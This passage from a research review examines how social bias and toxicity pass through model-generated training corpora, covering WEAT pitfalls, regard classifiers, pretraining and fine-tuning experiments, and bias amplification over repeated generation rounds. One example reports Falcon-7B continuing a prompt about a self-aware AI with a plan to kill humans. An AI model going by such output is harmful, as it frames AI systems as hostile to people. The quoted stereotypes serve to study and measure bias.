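The amount of text also matters, because a word's vector is more precise when the word appears more often. For pages in Indian languages, generated documents are about two and a half times as long as their seeds, so equal numbers of documents would give the generated side far more text. To avoid such differences, van Loon and colleagues drew 500,000 tweets from each area. They also started with one set of vectors trained on all areas together, continued the training separately for each area, and averaged five runs.

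Cosines from separately trained vectors can also differ in scale. If every cosine in one corpus were 20% smaller, the WEAT score would fall by 20%, but the effect size would not change because their spread would shrink by 20% too. In the Hindi comparison, both measures fell clearly for religion and caste, so a simple change of scale cannot explain those results.

A shift in topic is harder to rule out. In both the source and the generated text, "Kshatriya" is associated more with the names of marginalized castes, although it refers to high-ranking castes. This fits the earlier suggestion that the names of marginalized castes appear mostly in passages about caste. If the generated text contained fewer such passages, some links between these names and unpleasant words would weaken, even if the remaining passages were just as prejudiced.

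### When a group disappears from the text

A score can also fall because the generator leaves a group out. The effect is easiest to see with a measure that Valentini and colleagues recommend as an alternative to cosines. It compares how likely a word x is to appear near words from list A and near words from list B:

bias = ln [P(x near A) / P(x near B)]

In this invented example, A stands for mosques, B for temples and x for violence. The seeds contain 1,000 passages about temples, 50 of which (5%) mention violence. The generators leave these passages unchanged.

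| | Passages about mosques | With violence | Share | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.39 |
| First generator | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.69 |
| Second generator | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.69 |

The first generator rewrites 100 of the violent passages to remove the violence. The second drops 180 violent passages and 620 ordinary ones. Both halve the score, but the first raises the number of ordinary passages about mosques from 800 to 900, while the second reduces it to 180. A model trained on the second corpus would have little text to learn from about what happens in a mosque on a normal day.

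FastText can hide such a loss completely. It builds each vector partly from fragments of the word's spelling, so it can supply a vector for a caste name that never appears in the corpus. WEAT would then return a score for that caste even though the generator had removed its name from the text.

This is worth checking because Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" from a professional email in the chatbot audit, and all seven models in the news experiment reduced the share of words linked to Black people. Counting group names in the seeds and the generated text would reveal most such losses with very little effort.

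### Embedding scores and biased behavior

Developers care about bias in a corpus mainly because it may affect the systems they train on it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT predicts such effects. They made word vectors more or less biased and built hundreds of small systems on them, some to work out which person a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech. They then measured how well the systems worked for different groups.

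The researchers found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. For pronouns, they found a moderate correlation with word2vec vectors but none with FastText. They suggest that FastText's use of spelling fragments makes it less predictable, because changing one word also affects others that share its fragments.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argue that this test was partly unfair. For example, one of the WEAT lists compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task was about occupations. When they repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the test data, the correlations were moderate to high for some measures of system bias and close to zero for others. Matching the lists to the task therefore helps, but a lower WEAT score does not guarantee a fairer system.

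Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in text written by people. Using WEAT on seeds and generated text is closer to that purpose, though the frequency results show that its descriptions can also be wrong. All of these systems were much simpler than a large language model.

### Other measures

There is no agreed replacement for WEAT, and *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that the field has no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs. Scores from the alternative by Valentini and colleagues did not depend on word frequency in shuffled text, though they skewed slightly male throughout. The measure uses simple counts, so it also allows significance tests. However, it is noisy for rare words and misses synonyms unless the researcher adds them to the word lists.

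*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies individual sentences instead. Its pipeline first searches for 97 keywords that describe groups by attributes such as race, religion and disability. A small model then checks whether the keyword describes a person, so that "blind" counts in "blind student" but not in "blind date". A second small model labels the regard for the group in that sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

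They tried the method on English sentences from Common Crawl. Word counts alone linked "Arab" mainly with words such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian", which reveal little about stereotypes. The researchers then scored each word w for a group a and a regard label r as the smaller of two ratios:

score = min [P(w | a) / average over all groups, P(r | w, a) / average over the three labels]

A word scores highly for a label only if it is unusually common near mentions of the group and tends to come with that label. The top negative word for "Arab" was now "terrorist", and the positive ones included "generosity".

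This method would suit a comparison of seeds and generated text. It already counts mentions, so it would expose the second generator in the invented example, and it needs no separately trained vectors. But it measures regard, which is not the same as stereotyping. One of the paper's examples of a neutral sentence is a claim that Asian consumers prefer hot and spicy flavors, which generalizes about a whole group. In the race category, white people had by far the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20%, and some of these reported racist attacks.

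The small models were also trained on labels from Mixtral, and their agreement with it on spotting group mentions was only moderate (0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A Mixtral model also wrote Cosmopedia, so a classifier trained this way might miss the biases that Mixtral puts into the text.

Human raters, or a language model acting as a judge, could recognize a politely stated stereotype. But raters' backgrounds can affect their ratings, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes about crowdsourced labels. Neither can see patterns across a corpus when reading one document at a time, so researchers would have to record details such as each character's sex and occupation and compare the totals.

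### A design that could support a verdict

A convincing test would start from one fixed set of web pages and have several generators each rewrite every page in every style. The researchers would score the seeds and the generated text with the same measures, before and after filtering. This would show whether B(G) − B(S) is positive or negative for each combination of generator and style, and whether the filters caused part of the change.

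A second set of seeds would show what the generator contributes by itself. Zhang and colleagues describe fairness tests that use pairs of sentences identical except for the group they mention. Researchers could do the same with seeds, for example by giving the owner of a small business the surname Sharma in one copy of a page and Paswan in the other. For each finished text, y is 1 if it has a certain feature, such as presenting the owner as poor, and 0 if not. The generator's bias is then the average difference across the pairs:

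bias added = average of [y(text from the Paswan copy) − y(text from the Sharma copy)]

Because the two copies are otherwise the same, any consistent difference must come from the generator's response to the name. Steen and Markert used this approach for summaries, but it needs to be tested separately for expanding web pages into textbooks or stories. The approach works best for names. Swapping a few words does not turn a page about Ramadan into a sensible page about Diwali, so the unaltered seeds would still be necessary.

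When researchers compare embedding scores, the two corpora should contain the same number of tokens, and the researchers should report how often each listed word appears in each. They could train vectors from a shared starting point, as van Loon and colleagues did, and average several runs. Scoring a shuffled copy of each corpus would show how much of the result comes from word frequency alone. For confidence intervals, they should resample each seed together with all the texts generated from it, because texts from the same seed are not independent.

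The paired part would not need a very large corpus. Detecting a difference between 10% and 12% in the share of texts with some feature takes about 3,800 pairs, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Testing four generators and seven styles would take roughly 215,000 documents. Manoj and colleagues scored a million documents for each style, and generating a billion tokens took them about 300 GPU hours with either of their Hindi generators. At the average length of their documents, the paired test would require far fewer than a billion tokens.

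## Does a change in the corpus reach the model trained on it?

If generated text contains weaker stereotypes than its sources, a model trained on it should learn weaker ones too. Experiments with toxic language support this expectation, at least for base models. The evidence on stereotypes is much less consistent. In some experiments, editing the text about one group changed how a model treated another, and similar generated text increased bias in some models but reduced it in others. These results come from a single round of training. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports that over repeated rounds, bias can grow before there are strong signs that a model is deteriorating.

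### Toxicity in a model trained on textbook-like text

Microsoft's phi-1.5, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, was an early sign that generated text might make a model less toxic. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes its training text. About 20 billion tokens were new textbook-like material on 20,000 chosen topics, generated from prompts that included samples of web text for variety. Another 7 billion tokens came from the corpus of an earlier model. Only 6 billion tokens, all computer code, were not written by a model.

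The researchers wrote 86 prompts designed to provoke offensive answers and graded the answers by hand. They compared phi-1.5 with two larger base models trained mainly on web text.

| Model | Passed | Failed | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 54 | 13 |
| Falcon-7B | 19 | 50 | 17 |

Excluding the prompts that each model did not understand, phi-1.5 failed 42%, Llama2-7B 74% and Falcon-7B 72%. The published counts for phi-1.5 add up to 85 rather than 86, and we calculated the passes for the other two models by subtracting their other counts from 86.

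The researchers also used 6,541 sentences from ToxiGen about 13 demographic groups. This test doesn't require anyone to grade answers. It scores the model from 0 to 1, with a higher score if the model is less likely to produce the toxic sentences than the benign ones. Li and colleagues conclude that phi-1.5 is less prone to toxic output than some other base models, though not immune, and they attribute this to the textbook-like data and the absence of web text.

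The comparison cannot establish that cause, because the models differ in too many other ways. phi-1.5 has about a fifth as many parameters as the other two. It was trained on 150 billion tokens, in about five passes over its corpus, while the first Llama model with 7 billion parameters was trained on a trillion. Its corpus also covered different subjects, and much of it was about science, everyday life and code, where there is little reason to insult anyone.

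A better control would have been phi-1.5-web-only, a model of the same size and design that the same team had trained on 95 billion tokens of filtered web text and code. The team compared it with phi-1.5 on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but the hand-graded counts cover only phi-1.5 and the two outside models. Even hand-graded counts for phi-1.5-web-only would not have separated the effect of AI-written text from the effect of subject matter, because the textbooks were not rewritten versions of those web pages.

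One of the printed examples suggests that the content of the corpus did influence the model. Given a prompt about what an AI would do first after becoming self-aware, Falcon-7B continued with a plan to kill humans, as in much science fiction. Phi-1.5 shifted to an explanation of theory of mind, the ability to understand that others have their own thoughts. The team had chosen theory of mind as one of the subjects for the textbooks. But the example is about robots, so it isn't evidence about stereotypes of social groups.

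### Toxic pretraining text and later detoxification

The earlier experiment with rewritten hate speech also pointed to less toxic models, but it too lacked a control trained on the original text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled pretraining experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

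Without further treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. When continuing ToxiGen prompts, the model trained with no 4chan text scored 41.4 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model with 10% scored 49.5. Both models had the same design and were trained on the same clean text, so the 4chan text almost certainly caused the difference. This is good evidence that toxicity in a corpus reaches the base model.

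The order reversed when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. They used four methods:

- A prompt told the model to be respectful and avoid stereotypes.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained it further on examples of good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.
- Steering left the trained model unchanged but, as it wrote, shifted the activity of 30 attention heads, components that carry information between words, in a less toxic direction.

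| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean corpus | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Weak steering reduced toxicity more in the 4chan model than strong steering did in the clean one, and it did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering of the 4chan model did much more damage. When forum text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again but stayed below the clean model's.

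The proposed explanation is that a model needs examples of abuse to form a distinct concept of it. Models seem to represent concepts as directions in their internal activity. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, the researchers measure its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

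A value near 0 means that steering can change the concept without affecting others, and a value near 1 means that it will change another concept almost as much. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

They could not measure entanglement the same way in Olmo-1B because it has far too many concepts to list. Instead, they trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the activity of single attention heads. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% forum text than in the clean one, and more heads yielded especially accurate classifiers.

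This result complicates the case for generators that remove insults. A model trained only on polite rewrites would probably start out less toxic, but it might be harder to correct if it did learn abusive behavior. Rewrites that explain why a page is harmful could teach the concept without the abuse, but the experiment did not include any. It also measured only toxicity, and a politely stated preference for fair skin may not lie along the same direction as toxicity, so steering the model away from insults could leave that preference in place.

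### Side effects of removing stereotypes

Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested stereotypes more directly by editing English Wikipedia and training models on the result. They worked with six groups (women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims) and made one of three changes at a time:

- They removed sentences that a classifier had flagged as stereotyping one group.
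- They removed every sentence that mentioned the group.
- They swapped references to paired groups, such as women and men.

A generator can change its seed text in similar ways. It may leave out a hostile passage or stop mentioning a group, and the reversal of religious stereotypes in the Hindi trial resembled a swap.

Most of the experiments used two small models, TinyBERT with 14 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million. The researchers trained models from scratch, or continued training existing ones, on edited text from either all of Wikipedia or 5% of it. They then measured stereotypes with StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence. A score of 50 means the model has no overall preference, and a higher score means it tends to prefer the stereotyped version.

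The edits usually worked for the group they targeted, even with 5% of Wikipedia, which is some evidence that changes in a corpus reach the model. However, scores for other groups often moved away from 50. When TinyBERT was trained from scratch without the sentences that stereotyped men, it stereotyped women more, and Black people even more. Removing all mentions of Muslims raised its score for Christians.

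The same edit could have opposite effects in different models. Removing stereotypes of women reduced TinyBERT's stereotypes of men but increased GPT-2's. Swapping references to women and men lowered GPT-2's scores for all six groups, but swapping religious groups raised its score for Muslims, one of the groups the swap was meant to help. A developer who reversed religious stereotypes in a Hindi corpus would therefore need to test the trained model for caste and gender bias as well as religious bias.

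The researchers also gave LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, further training on Wikipedia text without any sentences that mentioned women.

| Group | StereoSet score before | StereoSet score after |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| Men | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Black people | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| White people | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| Christians | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Muslims | 59.5 | 55.5 |

The two increases are only 1.3 points each, and the "before" column comes from the original model, with no extra training. Further training on unedited Wikipedia might have changed the scores by as much.

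The results for the smaller models may be noisy too, because Zheng and colleagues used one random seed throughout. They take the lack of a pattern in the side effects as a warning that such edits are unpredictable, but random variation between training runs would also produce changes without a pattern. The falls for the targeted groups are more consistent, so they are harder to attribute to chance. Repeating each run with several seeds would show which side effects are real.

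The cause of the side effects is also unclear. The researchers checked which words in a sentence the models relied on most, and these had hardly changed even where the stereotype scores had. Tracing a model's behavior back to particular passages is difficult too. Influence functions estimate how much each piece of training text contributed to a prediction. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding the harmful records behind toxic output, so they had to adapt the method.

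### Fine-tuning on generated biographies and opinions

None of the edited Wikipedia text tests what happens when a generator adds its own biases. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied this by fine-tuning models on a mixture of real and generated text. They call the passing on of bias through such text "bias inheritance". Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the generated part itself. If D_a is the generated part and D the whole training set, the mixing ratio is

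γ = |D_a| / |D|

The ratios were 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The gender experiments used 3,600 biographies in total, so a ratio of 5% meant 180 generated ones. The real biographies came from Common Crawl, with equal numbers of women and men in each of six professions, including nurse, professor and software engineer.

The prompts introduced bias in several ways. Some asked for a biography of one person and stated the person's sex, age or culture, or implied it through a name. Others described two colleagues and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one", which forced a choice between groups. A neutral prompt gave only the profession. For cultural bias, prompts asked the model to answer questions from international opinion surveys as a person influenced by Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, or to judge which of two such people would agree more with a statement. None of the prompts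 contained a web page to rewrite.

After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model to identify people's professions from real biographies. Adding generated text raised its accuracy for men and lowered it for women, whatever the prompt type and ratio. In the paper's charts, accuracy was roughly 84 to 87% for women and 80 to 82% for men, so the gap narrowed, although Li and colleagues describe it as wider. This comparison is close to the equal-opportunity gap, and by that standard the model became more even, partly because it became less accurate for women.

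The salary results fit the paper's conclusion better. The model read biographies and recommended a salary for each person. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes but more for men, so a gap that already favored men widened for all but one type of prompt. Differences between the people in the biographies may partly explain the original gap, but they would not explain why the gap grew.

In the hiring test, the model chose from eight names, one woman's and one man's from each of the four cultures. It chose Spanish candidates more often, with a larger increase for men than for women, and Arabic candidates less often. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities, so leaving groups out of the prompt did not prevent bias.

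The cultural results were mixed. With 10 or 20% generated text, the model generally became better at detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and vulgarity, but even at low ratios it became worse at detecting bias and abuse aimed at particular groups, such as misogyny and homophobia. In the stories it wrote, negative adjectives became more common for Arabic characters with 20 and 50% generated text, and less common for Spanish ones.

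Other models did not all move in the same direction. With half of the training text generated, the researchers found these changes in the two employment tests:

| Model | Recommended salaries | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (four sizes) | Men's rose more | Women's share fell |
| GPT-4o-mini | Men's fell, women's rose | Women's share rose |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Women's rose more | Women's share rose |

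Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini already favored underrepresented groups because of its earlier tuning, and that training on its own text strengthened this bias. The larger Qwen3 models generally had wider salary gaps, so size did not prevent the effect. Because each model was trained on text it had written itself, we can't tell from these results whether the differences came from the text or from the model trained on it. Training several models on the same set of generated biographies would separate the two.

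### Three proposed causes and three remedies

The paper offers three explanations for bias inheritance, each a mismatch between generated and real data. The first is a mismatch in values. The model's answers to the survey questions often differed from those of real people, especially for Arabic and Chinese culture. The second is a mismatch in the balance of groups. Under the neutral prompt, Llama wrote about women more often than men in every profession except architect. The third is a mismatch in the text as a whole. Generated and real passages mostly occupied different regions of the model's internal representation.

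These are plausible causes, but the experiments did not vary them one at a time. The imbalance between groups fits the results especially poorly. More biographies of women should, if anything, help a model recognize women's professions, yet accuracy for women fell.

Each explanation led to a remedy. One was to put a warning that the text might contain bias in front of every generated passage. Another was to replace group labels and names with a placeholder and pronouns such as "she" with "they". The last added a penalty to training if real and generated text had different average representations:

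penalty = (average of φ over real text − average of φ over generated text)²

Here φ is the vector the model uses to represent a passage. All three remedies recovered some accuracy for women. The warning worked best for that task, and the penalty worked best for salaries and hiring. Masking was generally weaker. For cultural bias, none of the three worked consistently, and the warning sometimes did worse than masking alone.

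The penalty compares only averages, so it can miss large differences in stereotypes between two corpora. Suppose φ recorded only a person's sex and job. A corpus in which half the people are female nurses and half are male engineers would have the same average as one in which women and men are evenly spread across both jobs. The penalty would be zero, even though sex determines job in the first corpus and is unrelated to it in the second. Real representations record more than this, so the penalty can catch some of these differences, but it is not guaranteed to.

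All of these results come from fine-tuning. The models had already learned from a vast amount of text and received instruction tuning before they were fine-tuned on a few thousand biographies, or 89,600 for GPT-4o-mini. In pretraining, by contrast, generated text helps form the model's associations, and later instruction tuning may hide or correct some of them, as the 4chan experiment suggests for toxicity.

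According to *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model can pick up bias about a group even from generated text that never names that group. WEAT would miss such a bias because the test depends on the words for the group.

### The untested models trained on BhashaKritika

BhashaKritika, the corpus with the most detailed bias scores, could provide a more direct test because its creators, Manoj and colleagues, have already trained models on it. They ran two experiments with the architecture of LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open model. In the first, they continued training the existing model on 50 billion tokens, 30% of which were in Indian languages. That 30% came from the web in one version and from BhashaKritika in the other. In the second, they trained a new model on 15 billion tokens of Indian-language web text, then either repeated the same text three more times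 or switched to BhashaKritika.

The finished models scored similarly on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. In the first experiment, for example, the model trained on BhashaKritika scored 0.631 on a sentiment test in Indian languages, compared with 0.617 for the model trained on web pages, but it did worse at recognizing paraphrases (0.736 against 0.782). None of the reported tests measures social bias, so the lower WEAT scores for religion, caste and skin color apply only to the corpus.

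Testing these models for bias would take little compute compared with training them. Researchers could again use paired texts with different surnames and compare the probabilities each model gives to the same continuations. They could test for religious and gender bias in a similar way, with sentences written for the purpose.

Even so, a difference between the two versions would not show the effect of generation alone, because their sources also differ. Most of BhashaKritika came from English pages, whereas the web version was trained on pages in Indian languages. A cleaner experiment would train one model on a set of seed pages and another on the same number of tokens of text generated from them, and repeat each run several times. It would test both models before and after identical instruction tuning, since the 4chan experiment shows that the model with more toxic output before tuning can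 have less afterward.

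## What happens when generated text becomes the next source?

The experiments on trained models cover a single round, in which one model writes text and another learns from it. But models have written many web pages, so a developer who collects seed pages today may be giving a generator the output of an earlier one. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each round of this loop compounds the bias of the one before. Theory and experiments suggest that bias can grow this way, but that it can also settle at a new level or shrink. The outcome depends largely on how the generator selects words and how much human-written text enters each round.

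### How much of the web is model-written

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran an AI-text detector on each page's longest paragraph. By the first half of 2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as written or edited with AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

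A web crawl also contains older pages, so its overall share of AI text is lower. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates this share from 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots, correcting for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

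The model-written share may be quite different among seeds. Across the web, that share was 27.5% for the sites with the weakest links to other sites, such as small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% for the most central sites. It was also lower on .edu and .gov sites than on .com sites, and higher in English than in other languages. A filter that selects educational pages may therefore reduce the number of model-written seeds, unless it also favors the tidy prose that models write. BhashaKritika, the Indian-language corpus, drew mostly on English pages, which are more likely to be model-written.

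Model-written pages also differ in content. Dolezal and colleagues found that these pages scored 0.70 on average for positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for other pages, and were 33% more similar to each other in meaning. The study did not measure stereotypes, but model-written seed pages may be more cheerful and less varied even before a generator rewrites them.

### When a small shift grows and when it settles

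Suppose women make up 60% of the nurses in human-written text, and each generator raises the share by 4 percentage points above the share in its own training text. The next generator then trains on a mixture of the last one's output and fresh human text. If h is the share of women in human text, f the fraction of the mixture that is human, d the shift per round and x the share in the last generator's output, then

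next x = f × h + (1 − f) × x + d

The table shows the percentage of nurses who are women in each generator's output. The first generator trains only on human text.

| Round | No fresh human text | 20% human text | 50% human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| 3 | 72 | 70 | 67 |
| 5 | 80 | 73 | 68 |
| 10 | 100 | 78 | 68 |
| Limit | 100 | 80 | 68 |

Without human text in the mixture, the share of nurses who are women rises to 100%. With human text, it levels off at h + d/f, where h is the share in human text, d is the shift in the first round, and f is the fraction of the mixture that is human. The total shift is twice the first-round shift when half the mixture is human, and five times as large when a fifth is human. The same formula applies to a generator that weakens a stereotype. If d were −4 points and half the text were human, the share would settle at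 52%, down from 60% in human text.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general version of this result. In each round, people add m new examples and the current model adds k. If the training method never produces a model whose average bias differs from that of its training data by more than δ, then

total amplification ≤ [(m + k) / m] × δ

The fraction in brackets is 1/f. Their set-up keeps all earlier data in the training set, which slows the drift but doesn't change the limit. If 24% of a training mixture were model-written, as on the web today, the bound would be about 1.3 times the shift in one round. If a developer then made half of the corpus synthetic, only 38% would be human-written and the bound would double to about 2.6 times.

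The size of δ depends largely on how the model chooses its output. Always picking the most likely answer makes answers that are already more common in the training data even more common in the output, and low temperatures in text generation have a similar effect. Sampling from accurately learned probabilities, however, adds no bias for the next model to learn.

Taori and Hashimoto tested a model that picks the likeliest labels for people in pictures of various activities. For activities in which women made up 60 to 80% of the people in the original labels, and about 70% overall, the first model labeled about 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when models supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. For activities with mostly men, the labels drifted toward men. Fresh human labels made little difference here because the first model already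 exaggerated the imbalance so much. With a δ of 20 points and half the labels from people, the bound allows a rise of 40 points, which would put the share of women above 100%.

Text was more stable. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences from web pages, with models supplying 80% of the new examples. When the model sampled its words, the share of toxic completions was 14.5% both at the start and after 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the share fell to 11.5%. However, the same search raised the number of quotation marks per completion from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted bound.

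The bound assumes that the prompts come from the same distribution in every round and only the model's answers change. It would suit a project that rephrases one fixed set of human-written pages with successive generators. If the seeds are newly crawled each round, the prompts change too, because a generated page, including its invented characters, may become a seed.

A generator may also pull text toward its own habits rather than shift it by a constant amount. In the earlier formula for one round, a share n of the text is new and has bias M. If the same generator rewrites its own output t times, the remaining part of the original difference from M is

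(1 − n)^t

Ten rewrites remove 46% of the difference between the source's bias and the generator's if 6% of the text is new each time, and two rewrites remove 87% if 64% is new. Staying close to the source therefore gives less protection over many rounds than over one, but the bias settles at the generator's level rather than growing without limit.

### Five rounds of generated biographies

Proskurina and colleagues tested the loop on gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote a new set of biographies for the next round of training, and the researchers repeated this for five rounds.

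The researchers generated the biographies in two ways. For seeded text, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so it wrote about 52% of the finished text on average. For few-shot text, it read three human-written biographies from a profession and wrote a complete new one. The researchers also used two training schedules. In one, they continued training the previous round's model. In the other, they started from the same model each round, so earlier rounds could affect the newly trained model only through the text.

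Their main measure is the equal-opportunity gap. The model reads a real biography and chooses between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The researchers compare its accuracy for men and women in each profession, then combine the differences so that large ones count most:

overall gap = √[average over professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²]

They also used two tests of stereotypes. SoFA measures how much the probability a model gives to a stereotyped statement depends on the gender mentioned in it. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is neutral. The other two measures track general ability. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and MMLU tests academic knowledge, with guessing scoring about 25%.

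The table shows the results of continued training. Round 0 is the model trained on human-written biographies.

| Round | Gap, seeded | SoFA, seeded | CrowS-Pairs, seeded | Perplexity, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 0.509 | 57.81 | 16.07 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 0.649 | 61.25 | 13.60 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 0.758 | 56.87 | 12.83 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
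| 3 | 15.90 | 0.829 | 57.19 | 12.07 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 0.895 | 59.06 | 11.47 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 1.020 | 55.63 | 10.55 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model shows strong signs of decline, which they call "fairness collapse". The first round on seeded text fits this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points and SoFA by more than a quarter while MMLU hardly changed. But MMLU had dropped by 2.6 points after the second round and by 10 after the fifth, so any early warning came only a round or two before the decline.

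The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the model got better, because the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is often easier to predict. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with GPT-2, in which perplexity improved while the articles became repetitive and finally incoherent.

The stereotype measures also gave conflicting results. SoFA doubled on seeded text, but the CrowS-Pairs rate fluctuated and ended lower than it began. With few-shot text, the gap peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting level.

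That return is probably not a recovery, because by the fifth round the few-shot model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. A small gap is a good sign only if the model can still do the task. A model that ignores the biography and gives everyone the same answer is right equally often for men and women, so its gap is zero. The gap for attorneys may have closed this way, falling from 44 points in the second round to 0.2 in the fifth.

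The rise on seeded text is more convincing when broken down by profession. Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared differences. When the model had to choose between attorney and paralegal, its accuracy for real attorneys was 20.5 points higher for men at the start and 49 points higher after five rounds. For real nurses, with physician as the alternative, the gap in favor of women grew from 9 to 43 points. Mistaking female attorneys for paralegals and male nurses for physicians fits gender stereotypes. Proskurina and colleagues also name interior designers as a case of amplification, but that gap rose from 30 points to 49 in the fourth round and then fell to 21, below where it started.

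### Generated text or repeated training?

Repeated training on a small set of biographies could harm a model even if people had written them all, so Proskurina and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the human-written biographies as a control. Round 1 of this control is the same model as round 0 in the other experiments, so round 5 of the control corresponds to round 4 in the others.

| After four further rounds | Gap | MMLU | Perplexity | Accuracy on professions |
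|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 12.57 | 34.57 | 12.01 | 74.28 |
| Seeded text | 20.37 | 33.82 | 11.47 | 81.93 |
| Few-shot text | 13.93 | 26.85 | 11.48 | 76.53 |

In the human-only control, the bias gap stayed between 11 and 13 points throughout training, so repetition does not explain its rise to 20 on seeded text. But MMLU scores fell by 7.6 points in the control and 8.3 on seeded text, so too many passes over similar biographies explain most of that decline. The MMLU scores therefore cannot show whether generated text harms fairness before it harms general ability.

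The control also weakens some of the other evidence for amplification. Proskurina and colleagues point to a growing difference in how well the model predicts biographies of women and men. The difference went from −0.093 to −0.106 after four rounds of seeded text, but it also reached −0.103 in the control. The control has no SoFA or CrowS-Pairs scores, so repetition may also have caused part of the rise in SoFA.

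The schedule that restarted training each round gives cleaner evidence. After five rounds, the gap was 17.92 with seeded text and 18.90 with few-shot text, while MMLU was still at 39.14 and 37.31. With seeded text, the gap jumped to 17.51 in the first round, fell to 14.15 in the third and rose to 18.34 in the fourth. This looks more like a single increase followed by noise than a bias that compounds. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so repeated runs would be needed to tell which it was.

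The study also does not show whether the biographies became more stereotyped, because the researchers measured bias only in the trained models. For the generated text, they measured vocabulary and distance from human writing. In their printed example, the human-written biography of a dietitian mentions her love of Italian food, her Pilates teaching and her four children. The fifth-round version drops all of this and gives her a fellowship and a teaching post at Stanford, which is, if anything, a less traditional picture of a woman. Generic text could still widen the gap if it contained fewer details about what each profession does, because a model would then have to rely more on "he" and "she". Researchers could check this by counting such details in each round, since one example is not enough to settle it.

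The experiment differs from typical synthetic pretraining. A small base model continued biographies of about 80 tokens and then learned from its own output, with no filter to remove the "Read more" lines that appeared in the text. Web rewriting usually involves a larger, instruction-tuned generator that is given the whole page. Base and instruction-tuned models can also differ in their biases, as Trhlik and Stenetorp found for political slant, so neither the rise in the gap nor its size applies directly to web rewriting.

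### Political slant over repeated rounds

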